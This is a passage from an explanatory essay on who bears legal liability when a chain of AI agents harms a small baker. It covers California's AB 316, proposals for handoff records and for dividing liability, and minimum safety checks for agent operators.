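Current law gives the baker some protection, but mainly against the firm they dealt with. The assistant's operator may have promised in its contract to take reasonable care, or it may have excluded liability for other companies' agents. The baker has no contract with the vetting firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reviews the law of agency, product liability, employers' liability and contract, and finds that none of them divides responsibility along a chain. *Governing AI Agents*, from the CeRAI research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, also lists this as an unresolved problem.

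Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan points out in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that this leaves open which of several companies should pay.

She explains why older rules fit AI chains poorly. Product liability's rule on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas an AI agent may choose another company's agent while it is working. Employers' liability requires that someone authorized the agent's actions, and the baker never directly authorized the vetting agent. Courts can hold several companies responsible for the same harm, but they need to know what each one contributed, and most chains don't keep adequate records.

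Customers may have duties as well. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a person who chooses an AI agent carelessly could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then chooses others, a claim against that person would more likely be for negligent supervision. This could matter if the baker's agent harmed someone else, for example by ordering contaminated flour that sickened people who ate the bread.

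Srinivasan wants the law to require a record of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and a rule for dividing liability, for which she suggests three options. If a court found the purchasing firm 40 percent responsible for the baker's $8,000 loss and the vetting firm 60 percent responsible, but the vetting firm was bankrupt, the baker might be unable to collect the vetting firm's $4,800 share.

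| Rule | What the baker recovers |
|---|---|
| Each firm pays only its own share | $3,200 |
| Each firm is liable for the whole loss | $8,000 |
| The developer of the agent that coordinated the work is presumed mainly responsible | Up to $8,000, unless the developer shows that others were to blame |

Making each firm liable for the whole loss would bring γ in Hoshino's model closer to 1, because firms couldn't escape liability by hiring a weak subcontractor. It would also make the purchasing firm more careful about whom it hired. But a solvent firm could have to pay for mistakes it had no practical way to discover, and it might charge more or avoid small firms.

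The legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, because people can't interpret their decisions and they act at great speed and scale. Bonds and liability avoid part of this problem, since they affect the firm that runs the agent. Speed would still be a problem, because an agent could place thousands of bad orders before the first customer complained. Limiting how many orders the agent can have open would reduce the damage.

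### Higher prices and small orders

Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a "luxury good", with poorer users left to rely on unchecked agents. Firms that skip checks can also charge less and win business from those that don't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks for some kinds of work, such as financial transactions.

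A minimum set too high would waste money. If a check costs $1 and cuts the chance of losing the order's value by 10 percentage points, it is worthwhile only for orders of at least $10. A regulator might sensibly exempt smaller orders. But a fake mill could then take 1,000 orders of $9 without facing a compulsory check, or a purchasing firm could split a larger order to qualify. The retention rule gave lenders and fund managers good reason to prefer exempt business, and an exemption for small orders would do the same for agents' operators.

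Baxi's limit would help here because it counts all of an agent's open contracts together. An operator could get around it by registering many agents, so the limit would have to apply to the operator and everyone it controls. To enforce this, regulators would need reliable records of who owns each agent.

Bakers could also share the cost of checking a mill. A $1 check would cost 1,000 bakers a tenth of a cent each, so it would be worthwhile even for a $9 order. But each baker would prefer to let the others pay, as investors did with audits of mortgage pools. A mistake in the shared check would also affect all of them.
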